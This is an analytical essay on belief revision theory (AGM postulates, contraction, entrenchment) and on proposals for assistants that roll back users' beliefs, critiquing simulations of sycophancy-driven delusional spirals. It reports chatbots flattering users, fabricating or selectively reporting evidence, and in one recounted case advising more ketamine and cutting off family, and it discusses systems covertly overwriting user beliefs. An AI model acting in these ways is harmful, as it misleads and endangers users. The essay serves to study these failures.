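# What belief revision theory implies for assistants that track and restore a user's beliefs

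## What it means to track and restore a user's beliefs

Belief revision theory is the part of logic and philosophy that studies how a body of beliefs should change when new information comes in or an old belief loses its support. Most of its central results date from the 1980s and 1990s and were developed with databases, scientific theories and idealized reasoners in mind. *Playing games with knowledge* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) raises the same questions about ordinary people who talk to chatbots. It suggests that an AI assistant should track what its user believes and, when a conversation has misled the user, return them to an earlier state of belief. Formal theories of belief change seem like a natural place to find out when an assistant should do this.

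Beaumaster and Schrater's opening example is a user who thinks a neighbour is watching her. Suppose, to fill in the story, that she starts out unsure. The neighbour has a camera on his porch, and twice he seemed to know that she had been away. She brings it up with an assistant most evenings for six weeks, the assistant keeps calling her suspicion reasonable, and by the end she is certain. The assistant could now leave the belief alone, since neighbours do sometimes spy and the belief is hers. It could also argue against the belief, or try to return her to what she thought in the first week.

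Her messages alone won't settle the choice because, as Beaumaster and Schrater point out, a person who is investigating a suspicion and a person who has made up her mind and wants agreement can type exactly the same words. A warning or a good argument may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra and colleagues call this pattern, in which confidence in a false belief grows as the conversation goes on, a delusional spiral. Torres kept spiralling even after he came to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy,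 the tendency to say whatever validates the user. The paper cites the Human Line Project, which has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling.

Returning to earlier beliefs is appealing in cases like Torres's, because a few weeks earlier he had believed none of this. Beaumaster and Schrater call their version of the idea Belief Versioning and model it on git, a program that lets programmers save successive versions of their files and return to any of them.

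### Three things an assistant might restore

A file has one current version, which git can overwrite. A conversation about the neighbour involves at least three things that could be said to hold beliefs, and it matters whose beliefs the assistant is supposed to restore.

One is the assistant itself, which has beliefs in the loose sense that its answers take certain things for granted about the neighbour and his camera. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, a paper from October 2026, notes that an AI agent's beliefs may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and the model's parameters, which makes the classical theory harder to apply. The developers can still access all of these and, in principle, overwrite them.

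The user record is the assistant's stored description of what the user believes, such as "thinks neighbour is watching her; fairly sure". The technology to restore earlier versions of this record already works. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a copy of an assistant's entire long-term memory whenever something new is added. If the user mentions that she has moved to New York, the system stores the fact and creates a new version. She can later ask in ordinary words to undo something. The system looks for the version that best fits her request and makes it the current one, and the assistant is then supposed to answer as if the conversations after that version had never taken place.

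But the user remembers those conversations. Su and colleagues say that their system doesn't undo effects outside the assistant's memory. They have things like third-party services in mind, but the user's mind is outside that memory too. If the assistant rolls its record back to week one while the woman is in week six, the record describes her as she was, not as she is now. This is fine for a wrong address, which the user wants removed, but removing a belief she still holds makes the record less accurate. *Operative Contexts*, a paper on assistants with long-term memory, uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for the general danger that outdated or misplaced information steers what the assistant does without the user being able to see it. One partial remedy is to let users correct and delete what the assistant stores about them, as *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*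 (2026) recommends for systems that hold personal information.

Nobody can overwrite the woman's actual beliefs. An assistant can influence them only by speaking to her or by changing what she sees, for instance by showing her evidence it had left out before. Whether and how her beliefs then change depends on her.

The difference between a user and a record of the user is easy to miss in a simulation, where the user's belief is just a number in the program. In the simulations of Chandra and colleagues, that number changes only in response to what the chatbot says, which is at least the kind of way a chatbot could change a real person's belief. Beaumaster and Schrater use the same simulated user, but their rollback resets the number to a saved value without any message from the assistant. In a further test they replaced the simulated chatbot with GPT-4o, but the user was still simulated, and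 they acknowledge that full validation would need long-term studies with real people. Their program therefore restores something closer to a user record than to a user.

### Describing what someone believes

Researchers describe beliefs in two main ways. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who looks at a grey sky might have a credence of 0.7 that it will rain. Full belief has no degrees. You believe that today is Tuesday, or you believe that it isn't, or you have no view. Models of delusional spirals use credences, while the classical theory of belief revision uses full beliefs, and the choice affects what counts as a change. If the woman's credence that her neighbour is spying climbs from 0.6 to 0.9, that is a large shift in a model with credences, but in a model with full beliefs it might be a single step from suspending judgement to believing,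 or no change at all.

In the classical theory, a belief set is a set of sentences K that contains all of its own logical consequences, written K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of those consequences. So if the woman believes that her neighbour is abroad this week, and that nobody who is abroad can be standing behind the hedge, her belief set also contains the sentence that he isn't standing behind the hedge, whether or not she has put the two together. No real person reasons this well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) reports a more modest reading by the philosopher Isaac Levi, on which a belief set contains what a person is committed to believing rather than what she actually believes. That reading avoids this problem, but it should make the designer of an assistant cautious, because a user record in the form of a belief set would attribute many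 beliefs to the user that she'd be surprised to hear about.

A belief base is a smaller, finite set of sentences that the person holds explicitly and from which her other beliefs derive. The encyclopedia has an example of why the difference matters. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are identical, but when both learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still thinks Smith will vote for it and Bob now thinks she won't.

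An assistant that stored only Abe's and Bob's conclusions would have the same entry for both men and could not predict how a correction would change either man's beliefs. Abe and Bob share a belief set but are in different belief states. A belief state is everything a person believes at a time, how firmly they believe it, and what they would believe if they learned more. To predict the effect of a correction, the assistant would need a record closer to the whole belief state, which is hard to compile from chat messages.

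### Adding, removing and replacing beliefs

The classical theory has three basic operations. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. For example, if you hear that a friend has bought a dog, and this conflicts with nothing you already believe, you add it along with whatever follows from it and your other beliefs. In symbols, expanding a belief set K by a sentence p gives K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).

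Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes a belief. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, you have read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and then a knowledgeable friend tells you the book is a historical novel. You stop believing that Cleopatra had a child, but you don't start believing that she was childless.

Revision, written K \* p, adds a belief and removes others when needed to keep the whole consistent. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) gives a simple case. You believe that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. Then you learn that Massaguassú is in Brazil. You have to give up at least one of your earlier beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine whether it should be the one about John's birthplace, Pedro's birthplace, or their being compatriots.

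Contraction removes a belief without asserting its negation (*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, 2026). An assistant that says "What I told you about that camera was wrong" is asking the woman to contract. If it says "Your neighbour isn't spying on you", it is asking her to revise, and it would need evidence about the neighbour to say that honestly. It usually has none, but it may have very good evidence that some of its own earlier statements were false, so a request to contract will often be the most it can justify.

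### Rollback and selective removal

A snapshot is a saved copy of a belief state at one moment, and a rollback replaces the current state with an earlier snapshot. Selective removal takes out one input and the beliefs that depend on it, but keeps everything else the person has learned since. Rollback and selective removal are easy to confuse because both get rid of a bad belief.

Suppose that in week two the chatbot falsely tells the woman that her neighbour's model of camera records sound through walls, and she concludes that he has been listening to her phone calls. In week four a friend mentions that the neighbour works night shifts, which would explain why his lights are on at three in the morning. Rolling her beliefs back to week one would remove the false claim about the camera and the conclusion about the phone calls. It would also remove her belief that he works night shifts, which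 is her best evidence that nothing sinister is going on. Selective removal would remove only the claim and the conclusion.

Stated like this, selective removal looks clearly better, and methods for it now exist for an AI agent's own beliefs. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps a list of justifications for each belief. When an input turns out to be bad, the procedure withdraws the beliefs that depend on it and tries to derive them again from the good reasons that remain. Any belief whose justifications have no connection to the bad input provably survives. If the woman had a separate reason to think her neighbour listens to her calls, such a procedure could use it to restore that belief.

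A rollback needs only a saved copy and a date, but selective removal requires knowing which beliefs depend on which. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* warns that wrong judgements about dependency lead to both missed and unnecessary revisions. In an assistant's memory, the developer can at least store the links between beliefs explicitly. Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, uses the example of a design client who used to prefer warm tones and now prefers cool ones. Park's system keeps the old entry, marks the new one as replacing it, and follows the stored links to find earlier decisions that relied on the old preference. People have no such stored links, so the woman herself may not know whether the camera or the lights convinced her.

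Park's client also shows that rolling back to a snapshot free of the chatbot's errors can still restore outdated beliefs. The entry about warm tones may have been correct when the system stored it, and then the client's taste changed. Belief revision theorists reserve the word "updating" for changing beliefs because the world has changed, as opposed to learning more about a world that has stayed the same. If the neighbour took his camera down in week four, a snapshot from week one contains a belief that was true at the time and is false now.

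### Where the theories come from

The formal study of these problems grew out of computer science and philosophy. Programmers needed ways to update databases without leaving contradictions in them, and in 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems, programs that record the reasons for each belief and withdraw beliefs whose reasons fail. In philosophy, Levi set out many of the field's problems in the 1970s, while Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson were studying how legal codes change and Peter Gärdenfors was working on conditional sentences. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's *On the logic of theory change* (1985) set out what became the standard theory, known as AGM after their initials. It states conditions that any rational contraction or revision should meet.

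AGM dealt with a single change to a single belief set. People, especially chatbot users, change their minds repeatedly, so researchers turned to repeated revision in the 1990s. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl made the best-known proposal. Their first version, from 1994, partly contradicted AGM, and they fixed it in 1997 by applying revision to whole belief states instead of belief sets.

Park (2026) applies AGM and the theory of belief bases to an AI agent's memory. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) propose restoring a user's beliefs, which seems to need belief revision theory. But they take their tools from game theory and git, and don't cite AGM, Doyle, or Darwiche and Pearl.

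In AGM, an operation takes a belief set and an input and returns a new belief set. The theorists wrote this for an agent revising its own beliefs. For such an agent, or for a programmer with a database, working out what the new beliefs should be is enough to put them in place. An assistant can't do this with a user's beliefs. It has to guess the woman's belief set from what she types. It also needs some idea of which beliefs she would be most reluctant to give up, and Almeida and Casals observe that AGM requires such an ordering but offers little guidance on how to get one from users. Even with both, the assistant can only offer her an input, and she may dismiss it, whereas standard AGM revision always accepts the input.

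The theory's scope is also narrower than the assistant's. It deals mainly with whether beliefs are consistent, and much less with whether they are true. If the woman has fitted the camera, the lights and the drawn curtains into a consistent story about her neighbour, AGM gives no reason to revise it, even if it is false.

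## Restoring a saved snapshot

The simulated user behind Belief Versioning tries to answer one question, such as whether her neighbour is spying on her. Chandra and colleagues designed her to reason as well as anyone could, so if she still spirals into a false belief, careless thinking can't fully explain why real people do.

### How a rational user spirals

The user starts with a credence of 0.5 that the neighbour is spying. In fact he isn't. The evidence is weak and comes as yes-or-no observations, such as whether his lights came on just as she got home. Each observation points towards spying with probability 0.6 if he is spying and 0.4 if he isn't. A round of conversation then has four steps:

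1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her credence. At a credence of 0.7, she says that he is spying seven times out of ten.
2. The chatbot privately receives a few observations.
3. The chatbot reports one observation to her.
4. She changes her credence by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should move a probability.

At the third step, with probability π (the sycophancy rate), the chatbot reports whatever will most increase her credence in the opinion she has just voiced, and it may make the observation up. Otherwise it picks a real observation at random and reports it truthfully. A naive user assumes that every report is random and truthful. Each reported sign of spying therefore multiplies her odds that spying is happening by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and twelve more signs for than against are enough to raise her credence from 0.5 to above 0.99.

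Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user's credence in the false answer reaches 99%. They ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each setting and found that naive users spiral more often as π rises. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, rebuilt the model with 50-round conversations and found that 44.5% spiraled at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1. A rate of about one half makes sense at π = 1, where the chatbot always flatters. It amplifies whichever opinion the user happens to voice early on, so about half of the users become certain of the falsehood, and most of the others presumably become certain of the truth in the same way.

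Restricting the chatbot to true statements and warning the user both make spirals rarer, but neither solves the problem. A truthful chatbot can still mislead by choosing which truths to report, so even at π = 0.1 spirals remain significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. An informed user doesn't know π, but she estimates it as she goes along and discounts what she hears accordingly. She spirals far less often than a naive user, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.6 her risk falls again, because such constant flattery is easy to spot. When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, the truthful chatbot was more dangerous to an informed user than the one that makes things up. They suspect that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces for her to notice.

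In Konigsberg's version, informed users almost never spiral (under 0.2% at every sycophancy rate), but that doesn't mean they learn much. At π = 0.8, someone who later talks to an informed user ends up 9.4 percentage points further from the truth than if that user had talked to an impartial chatbot. For a naive user, the difference is 9.8 points. Konigsberg calls this hidden distortion. Some of it may be ignorance, because an informed user who concludes that her chatbot is unreliable has little to pass on, as her belief stays near 0.5.

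There is some evidence that real conversations contain the loop in this model. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted statistical models to the chat logs of people who had experienced delusions. A model in which the user and chatbot influence each other fitted significantly better than one in which the chatbot does not influence the user.

### Two kinds of user

Beaumaster and Schrater add two types of user to this model: growth-seekers, who are investigating a suspicion, and validation-seekers, who want agreement. Neither type gives up anything by sending a message, which economists call cheap talk. The usual way to tell such types apart is to find a signal that requires one type to give up more than the other.

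The costly signal here is friction, meaning some resistance to the user's growing confidence. Suppose a user gets value v from a conversation, and friction of strength F reduces that value by 0.2F for a growth-seeker and 0.8F for a validation-seeker. The growth-seeker still benefits overall if F is below 5v, while the validation-seeker loses overall if F is above 1.25v. Between these limits, growth-seekers should accept friction and validation-seekers should resist it, so a user's response shows which type they are. Beaumaster and Schrater set F to 0.3, which lies between the limits only if v is between 0.06 and 0.24.

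The fourfold difference in cost is an assumption. Beaumaster and Schrater instead derive a ratio of about 1.86 from older research on confirmation bias, and their method still works nearly as well at that ratio. It mostly fails at a ratio of 1.2.

### When the system intervenes

The system watches two quantities. One is the velocity of the user's credence P, its average change per turn over the last two turns:

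V = (Pₜ − Pₜ₋₂) / 2

The other is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

S = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every combination of an answer about the neighbour and a possible level of sycophancy in the chatbot, since this user, like the informed user of Chandra and colleagues, has beliefs about both. Entropy is highest when all combinations seem equally likely and zero when she is certain. The system applies friction when V is above 0.01 and entropy is falling by more than 0.02 per turn. Friction moves her credence part of the way back to 0.5:

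P(new) = (1 − F) · P(Bayes) + F · 0.5

Here P(Bayes) is the credence she would have reached by Bayes' rule alone. A growth-seeker accepts the new value, while a validation-seeker drifts back towards P(Bayes). A resistance parameter ρ, set to 0.6, determines how far the validation-seeker drifts.

After trying 16 combinations of thresholds, Beaumaster and Schrater concluded that detection depends on entropy and that velocity adds nothing. However, velocity makes the trigger sensitive to direction. Entropy also falls when a user becomes certain that her neighbour is innocent, and in that case the system does not intervene. It falls, too, as she learns how sycophantic the chatbot is, which she needs to know.

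The system has no information about whether the neighbour is really spying, so a user who is becoming confident of something true gets the same friction as one who is spiralling. Beaumaster and Schrater acknowledge that a badly calibrated system could suppress accurate beliefs.

### Saving and restoring

At every turn the system decides whether the user's belief state is healthy enough to save, which in git's vocabulary is a commit. It saves a snapshot if all of these hold:

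S > 1.0, |V| < 0.02, and 0.1 < P < 0.9

These conditions mean that the user is uncertain, her credence is changing slowly, and it isn't close to 0 or 1. Whether uncertainty is a good sign of health is a separate question. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question can contribute at most 1 bit of entropy (0.69 nats), so the user can meet the entropy threshold only if she is also unsure about the chatbot.

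The velocity condition misses slow changes. Suppose a user's credence that her neighbour is a spy rises by 0.01 per turn. It goes from 0.5 to 0.9 in forty turns without ever triggering friction, and as long as she remains unsure about the chatbot, the system saves her state as healthy throughout. The latest snapshot could then record a credence of 0.89.

Beaumaster and Schrater recognize that a slow spiral could stay below the trigger, and suggest that human reviewers watch a health score for a sustained decline:

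health = P(1 − P) + 0.1 · S

The first term is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, 0.16 at 0.8 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Beaumaster and Schrater also tested whether the score is stable, meaning its expected drop is no more than a small allowance proportional to friction. Between 36% and 50% of turns broke this condition, so they use the score for monitoring, not as a guarantee.

What triggers a rollback is resistance. After each use of friction, the system compares how far the user's credence now is from 0.5 with how far it would be if friction had acted on her previous credence and nothing else had happened. It classes her reaction as that of a validation-seeker if

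|Pₜ₊₁ − 0.5| > |(1 − F) · Pₜ + F · 0.5 − 0.5| + ε

where the tolerance ε is 0.05. It then updates its confidence that she is a validation-seeker:

γ = (resistant reactions + 1) / (all reactions + 2)

When γ exceeds 0.7, the system rolls her back to the most recent snapshot (a checkout, in git terms). Two resistant reactions in a row from the start are enough to trigger this, since they give γ = 3/4, while one gives only 2/3.

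### An honest user who looks resistant

The test assumes that a cooperative user's credence moves only because of friction, but she may also learn something as the conversation continues. Suppose a growth-seeker has a credence of 0.8. With F = 0.3, the rule predicts that she will move to 0.71, which is 0.21 from 0.5. If she also meets one more observation that points towards spying, with the usual likelihood ratio of 1.5, and takes it at face value, Bayes' rule raises her credence to 0.857. Friction then lowers it to 0.75, which is 0.25 from 0.5. Although she has accepted the friction completely, she is 0.04 further from 0.5 than the rule predicts, so any tolerance below 0.04 would class her as a validation-seeker.

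At the tolerance of 0.05 that Beaumaster and Schrater use, she just passes. A growth-seeker who starts at 0.7 doesn't. The rule expects a distance of 0.14, and after one supporting observation she lands at 0.694, which overshoots by 0.054. The same thing happens from any starting credence between 0.5 and about 0.73, so the people most exposed to this mistake are those who only lean towards a belief. Working through the formulas for both types gives the following:

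| Credence before | Next observation | Growth-seeker ends at | System's verdict | Validation-seeker ends at | System's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | for spying | 0.75 | growth | 0.81 | validation |
| 0.8 | against spying | 0.66 | growth | 0.70 | growth |
| 0.7 | for spying | 0.69 | **validation** | 0.74 | validation |
| 0.7 | against spying | 0.58 | growth | 0.60 | growth |

In the two rows where the observation counts against spying, the system mistakes the validation-seeker for a growth-seeker. In these cases the verdict depends more on which evidence the user has just seen than on what she wants from the conversation. A sycophantic chatbot will mostly show a user who leans towards the spying hypothesis evidence for it. Two such observations, each accompanied by friction, would make the system roll back the beliefs of an honest user whose credence started at 0.7, as long as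 it was still below about 0.73 at the second observation.

### Results in simulation

Beaumaster and Schrater ran 1,000 conversations of 50 turns each for every method, with a sycophancy rate of 0.9. They count a conversation as a spiral when credence in spying passes 0.9, a lower threshold than the 0.99 Chandra and colleagues use.

| Method | Conversations that spiral | Mean final credence in spying |
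|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 53.6% | 0.54 |
| Friction alone | 16.6% | 0.40 |
| Belief Versioning | 9.0% | 0.32 |
| Predictive control | 0.0% | 0.50 |

The first figure is surprising because Konigsberg's informed users, who like this user estimate the chatbot's sycophancy, hardly ever spiral. The lower threshold may explain part of the difference, but Beaumaster and Schrater don't discuss it.

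Predictive control applies friction continuously, in proportion to an estimated risk of spiralling. It prevents every spiral, but Beaumaster and Schrater reject it because it holds everyone's credence near 0.5, where nobody learns anything. To catch this kind of failure, they propose a learning preservation criterion: a method passes only if the mean final credence lies outside 0.45–0.55. Versioning passes with a mean of 0.32. They also list the conversations without intervention as a pass, although their mean of 0.54 is inside the range.

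Checking that a safeguard hasn't simply stopped people from learning is worthwhile, but a mean is a poor way to do it. Without intervention, more than half of the users finished above 0.9 and the mean was still only 0.54, so the rest must have averaged below 0.15. The users had split into two confident camps, both far from the mean.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on versioning's mean of 0.32. The system intervenes only when credence in spying is rising, so it should have little effect on users heading towards 0. If so, and 9% of users are above 0.9, the remaining users must average about 0.4 to 0.5 for the overall mean to be 0.32. Predictive control holds people close to that level. Versioning could therefore produce a low mean by freezing half of the users near the middle while the other half drifts down, and this would count as learning under the criterion.

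The results for the two types are also weaker than they first appear. Beaumaster and Schrater report that 38.7% of validation-seekers and 0.8% of growth-seekers spiral, a 48-fold gap that they take as support for their theory. But validation-seekers spiral more because the program makes them resist friction, and the size of the gap depends on how strongly they resist. The gap is 1.8-fold with ρ at 0.3 and more than 300-fold with ρ at 0.9. Oddly, the growth-seekers' rate also drops from 5.8% to 0.8% when ρ goes from 0.5 to 0.6, even though ρ doesn't appear in the formula for how they update.

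The system identified 67.9% of validation-seekers, but its overall accuracy in telling the user types apart was 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Beaumaster and Schrater acknowledge the high error rate. They suspect that friction contributes to it by pushing everyone's credence towards 0.5, which makes resistant users look cooperative. They suggest imposing the burden of friction one turn before moving the user's credence, and observing how she reacts in between.

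Spirals under versioning also jump oddly, from 9.0% to 21.3%, when the sycophancy rate goes from 0.90 to 0.91. Without intervention, they rise only from 53.6% to 57.3%. At 0.99, 36.2% still spiral under versioning. These figures come from an appendix, but the paper's limitations section lists rates of 0.95 and 0.99 as untested. Until someone explains the jump, 9.0% is best read as the result for a sycophancy rate of 0.90 only.

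### GPT-4o as the chatbot

Beaumaster and Schrater tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with instructions to be highly sycophantic. The program classifies each reply as confirming or disconfirming the simulated user's suspicion and passes her only a 1 or a 0, not the text of the reply.

About four in ten replies were ambiguous, and the results depend heavily on how the program counts them. In their main analysis, Beaumaster and Schrater count an ambiguous reply as confirming because, they argue, a failure to disagree works as validation. The alternative is to count it as 0, which the formulas treat as evidence against spying. They describe this option as neutral, but a user who can receive only a 1 or a 0 has no neutral option.

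| Method | Spirals if ambiguous replies confirm | Spirals if they count as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 55.8% |
| Friction alone | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Belief Versioning | 16.5% | 37.0% |

Under the second coding, friction alone does much better than versioning. Versioning also does worse than it did under the first coding, although the user now receives less support for her suspicion. Beaumaster and Schrater present the two methods as different compromises between safety and learning, and say they don't know which coding is closer to the truth. The case for snapshots over friction therefore depends on how one chooses to read vague replies.

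Even in the favourable column, versioning protected users less than the 16.5% figure suggests. The mean final credence under versioning was 0.82, so the users who didn't count as spiralling still finished, on average, about 80% sure that their neighbour was a spy. One reason might be that the commit rule allows snapshots of people who are already mostly convinced. The learning preservation criterion required only a mean above 0.55 for this test, so a high credence in the false belief counted as a pass.

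Beaumaster and Schrater also found that GPT-4o hardly ever causes spirals without the sycophantic instructions, and conclude that the danger lies more in how companies deploy a model than in the model itself. Studies of longer and more realistic conversations make this hard to accept. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, took the chat histories of 18 people who had been through delusional spirals and had various models write the next reply. GPT-4o's replies showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing the user's delusion, 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. Moore and colleagues deliberately picked harmful stretches of conversation, so these rates describe the situations in which someone might want a rollback, not ordinary use. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) likewise put GPT-4o in a high-risk group of models whose responses tended to get worse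 as a delusional conversation grew longer, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective.

Current models differ too much for a single sycophancy rate to represent them all. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far a model's answers shift with the user's apparent opinion. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored about 0 and GLM-5.2 scored 28, which means GLM-5.2's answers moved on average 28% as far as the user's stance. When users assigned a task instead of asking a question, every model scored higher, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19. These scores don't translate into values of π, but they suggest that the need for a system like Belief Versioning varies a lot with the model and the kind of request.

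### Overwriting the user

In the simulation, validation-seekers can resist friction, but no user can resist the checkout. It always overwrites the user's beliefs completely, even though the system reserves it for the users it has judged most resistant. Beaumaster and Schrater do warn that real people reason from motives and don't update by Bayes' rule. One of their ideas for future work is to have a second AI agent argue against the entrenched belief, and an assistant could at least do that with a real user.

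Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, model recovery without overwriting beliefs. In their equations, flattery and the user's fondness for it reinforce each other. She settles back into a moderate view unless this feedback exceeds a critical strength, at which point moderate views become unstable and she slides towards certainty one way or the other. Authentic outside evidence can then bring her back if it is strong enough to overcome the feedback. If something like this is right, restoring a snapshot of her earlier uncertainty wouldn't help for long while the same chatbot kept flattering her, because she would be back at the point from which she first slid.

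Restoring a snapshot may even leave the user less protected than before. If a snapshot holds her whole belief state, as the notation suggests, it includes her earlier estimate of how sycophantic the chatbot is, and restoring it erases anything she has since learned about that. Beaumaster and Schrater point out that rollbacks would destroy the genuine learning that growth-seekers value, as part of their argument that growth-seekers have no reason to pose as validation-seekers. Their simulation understates this loss because the user learns everything through the chatbot. It leaves out, for example, a friend who might mention halfway through that the neighbour works night shifts.

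## Changing as little as possible

A rollback discards whatever the user has learned since the snapshot. AGM, by contrast, starts from the principle that a rational agent should keep every belief that new information doesn't force it to give up.

Gärdenfors (1992) justifies this in *Belief Revision* with the criterion of informational economy. Information usually takes effort to get, so an agent shouldn't lose any of it unnecessarily. The criterion is persuasive when applied to people. Most of what people know about their street, job or health took them years to learn, and they often couldn't say where they learned it. One false belief among thousands is hardly a reason to disturb the rest. The criterion also requires little of an assistant, which can leave the user's other beliefs alone without first deciding whether each one is justified.

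### The postulates

Alchourrón and colleagues stated their conditions as postulates, which many methods can meet. Six basic postulates govern contraction. The symbol ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", and ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

| Contraction | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result contains all its own consequences |
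| Success | p ∉ K ÷ p, unless p is a logical truth | The belief really goes |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | Contraction never adds anything |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | Removing a belief you don't hold changes nothing |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ÷ p = K ÷ q | Wording makes no difference |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Putting the belief back restores everything lost with it |

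The six for revision run parallel to these, except that consistency takes the place of Recovery.

| Revision | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K \* p = Cn(K \* p) | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Success | p ∈ K \* p | The agent always accepts the input |
| Inclusion | K \* p ⊆ K + p | Nothing comes in except the input and what follows from it and the old beliefs |
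| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K \* p = K + p | If the input contradicts nothing, simply add it |
| Consistency | K \* p is consistent if p is | Revision doesn't create contradictions |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K \* p = K \* q | Wording makes no difference |

Two supplementary postulates for revision together require that revising by "p and q" gives the same result as revising by p and then adding q, as long as q doesn't conflict with the beliefs held after revising by p.

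The Levi identity, named after Isaac Levi, connects the two operations:

K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Revising by p means first removing the belief that p is false, if you have it, and then adding p. All the difficult choices are in the removal.

### Choosing what to give up

A second user believes that her doctor is reliable (r) and that if so, the medicine she takes is safe (r → s). It follows that the medicine is safe (s). An assistant then persuades her that it is unsafe (¬s). To accept this without contradiction, she has to give up s, which requires her to give up at least one of r and r → s as well.

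The method of Alchourrón and colleagues begins with the largest parts of her belief set that don't imply s. Adding any missing belief back to one of these parts would make it imply s again. Among her beliefs about the doctor and the medicine, there are two such parts. One keeps the trust and drops the link, and the other does the reverse. A selection function picks the best part, or several equally good ones, and the contracted belief set is whatever the chosen parts have in common. Methods of this kind are called partial meet contractions, and they are exactly the methods that satisfy the six contraction postulates.

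A sensible function sometimes has to choose more than one part, even though each extra choice loses information, but it can't always choose all of them. If it always chooses exactly one, then revising by anything that contradicts her beliefs gives her an opinion on every question, including whether the number of swans in Sweden is even. If it always chooses all of them, such a revision leaves her with only the new belief and its logical consequences.

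Entrenchment offers a more natural way to describe the choice. Write s < q if q is more entrenched than s, so that she would give up s first. A belief can't be more entrenched than anything that follows from it, because giving up the consequence means giving up the belief too. The user then revises by keeping the old beliefs that are more entrenched than "the medicine is safe" and adding the new one:

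K \* ¬s = Cn({q ∈ K : s < q} ∪ {¬s})

The user's beliefs that her doctor is reliable and that if her doctor is reliable, the medicine is safe together imply that the medicine is safe, so they can't both be more entrenched than that conclusion. Suppose only the conditional belief is more entrenched, perhaps because she has always thought that no good doctor would prescribe something dangerous. When she accepts that the medicine is unsafe, she keeps the conditional and stops believing that her doctor is reliable. She also gains the belief that her doctor is not reliable, because the conditional and "the medicine is unsafe" together imply it, even if the assistant never mentioned the doctor.

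If she had kept the trust instead, she would now believe that a reliable doctor had prescribed an unsafe medicine. Neither change is clearly smaller, since each option keeps a belief that the other loses and adds one that the other avoids. Rott proved in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that when an input contradicts what the agent believes, any two ways of accepting it each make some change that the other doesn't. The instruction to change as little as possible therefore isn't enough to determine a revision without an added ordering such as entrenchment.

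The postulates alone don't prevent drastic losses either. An agent can satisfy all of them and still forget everything except the new information whenever that information contradicts an old belief. Rott calls such revisions amnesic. Freund and Lehmann (1994) likewise observe in *Belief revision and rational inference* that the postulates don't seem to require keeping old beliefs when new information conflicts with them, which is when keeping them matters most.

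To spare a user's unrelated beliefs, an assistant would need a further condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of such conditions that goes back to Rohit Parikh's work in 1999. The assistant would split a belief set into parts that share no vocabulary and let an input change only the parts it concerns. This is compatible with the AGM postulates, and it would keep a message about a medicine from removing the user's beliefs about her sister's new job.

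### Accepting every message

Under AGM, the user's believing the assistant about the medicine can't count as a mistake, because Success puts every input into the revised belief set. Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021), in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, say that revision applies when new information is "considered correct beyond any doubt". They rank success first, consistency second and minimal change third. Freund and Lehmann add that the agent must have some good reason to prefer the input to her old beliefs, and that preferring the input is obviously wrong in some situations. So these theorists don't hold that people should believe whatever they hear. But AGM assumes that the input deserved belief, and whether it did is often the main question about a conversation with a chatbot.

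Changing the input from "the medicine is unsafe" to "the assistant told me that the medicine is unsafe" might save Success, since the user can accept the new input without harm, but the standard theory isn't built for inputs of this kind. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, point out that it treats an observation as carrying no information beyond its own content, although most observations carry more. If you are trekking in Nepal and observe that it is raining in Boston, you have probably also learned that Nepal has cable television. Similarly, each agreement from a chatbot that agrees with everything is also evidence about the chatbot. Even if the theory allowed for this, the user would still have to decide whether the medicine is unsafe.

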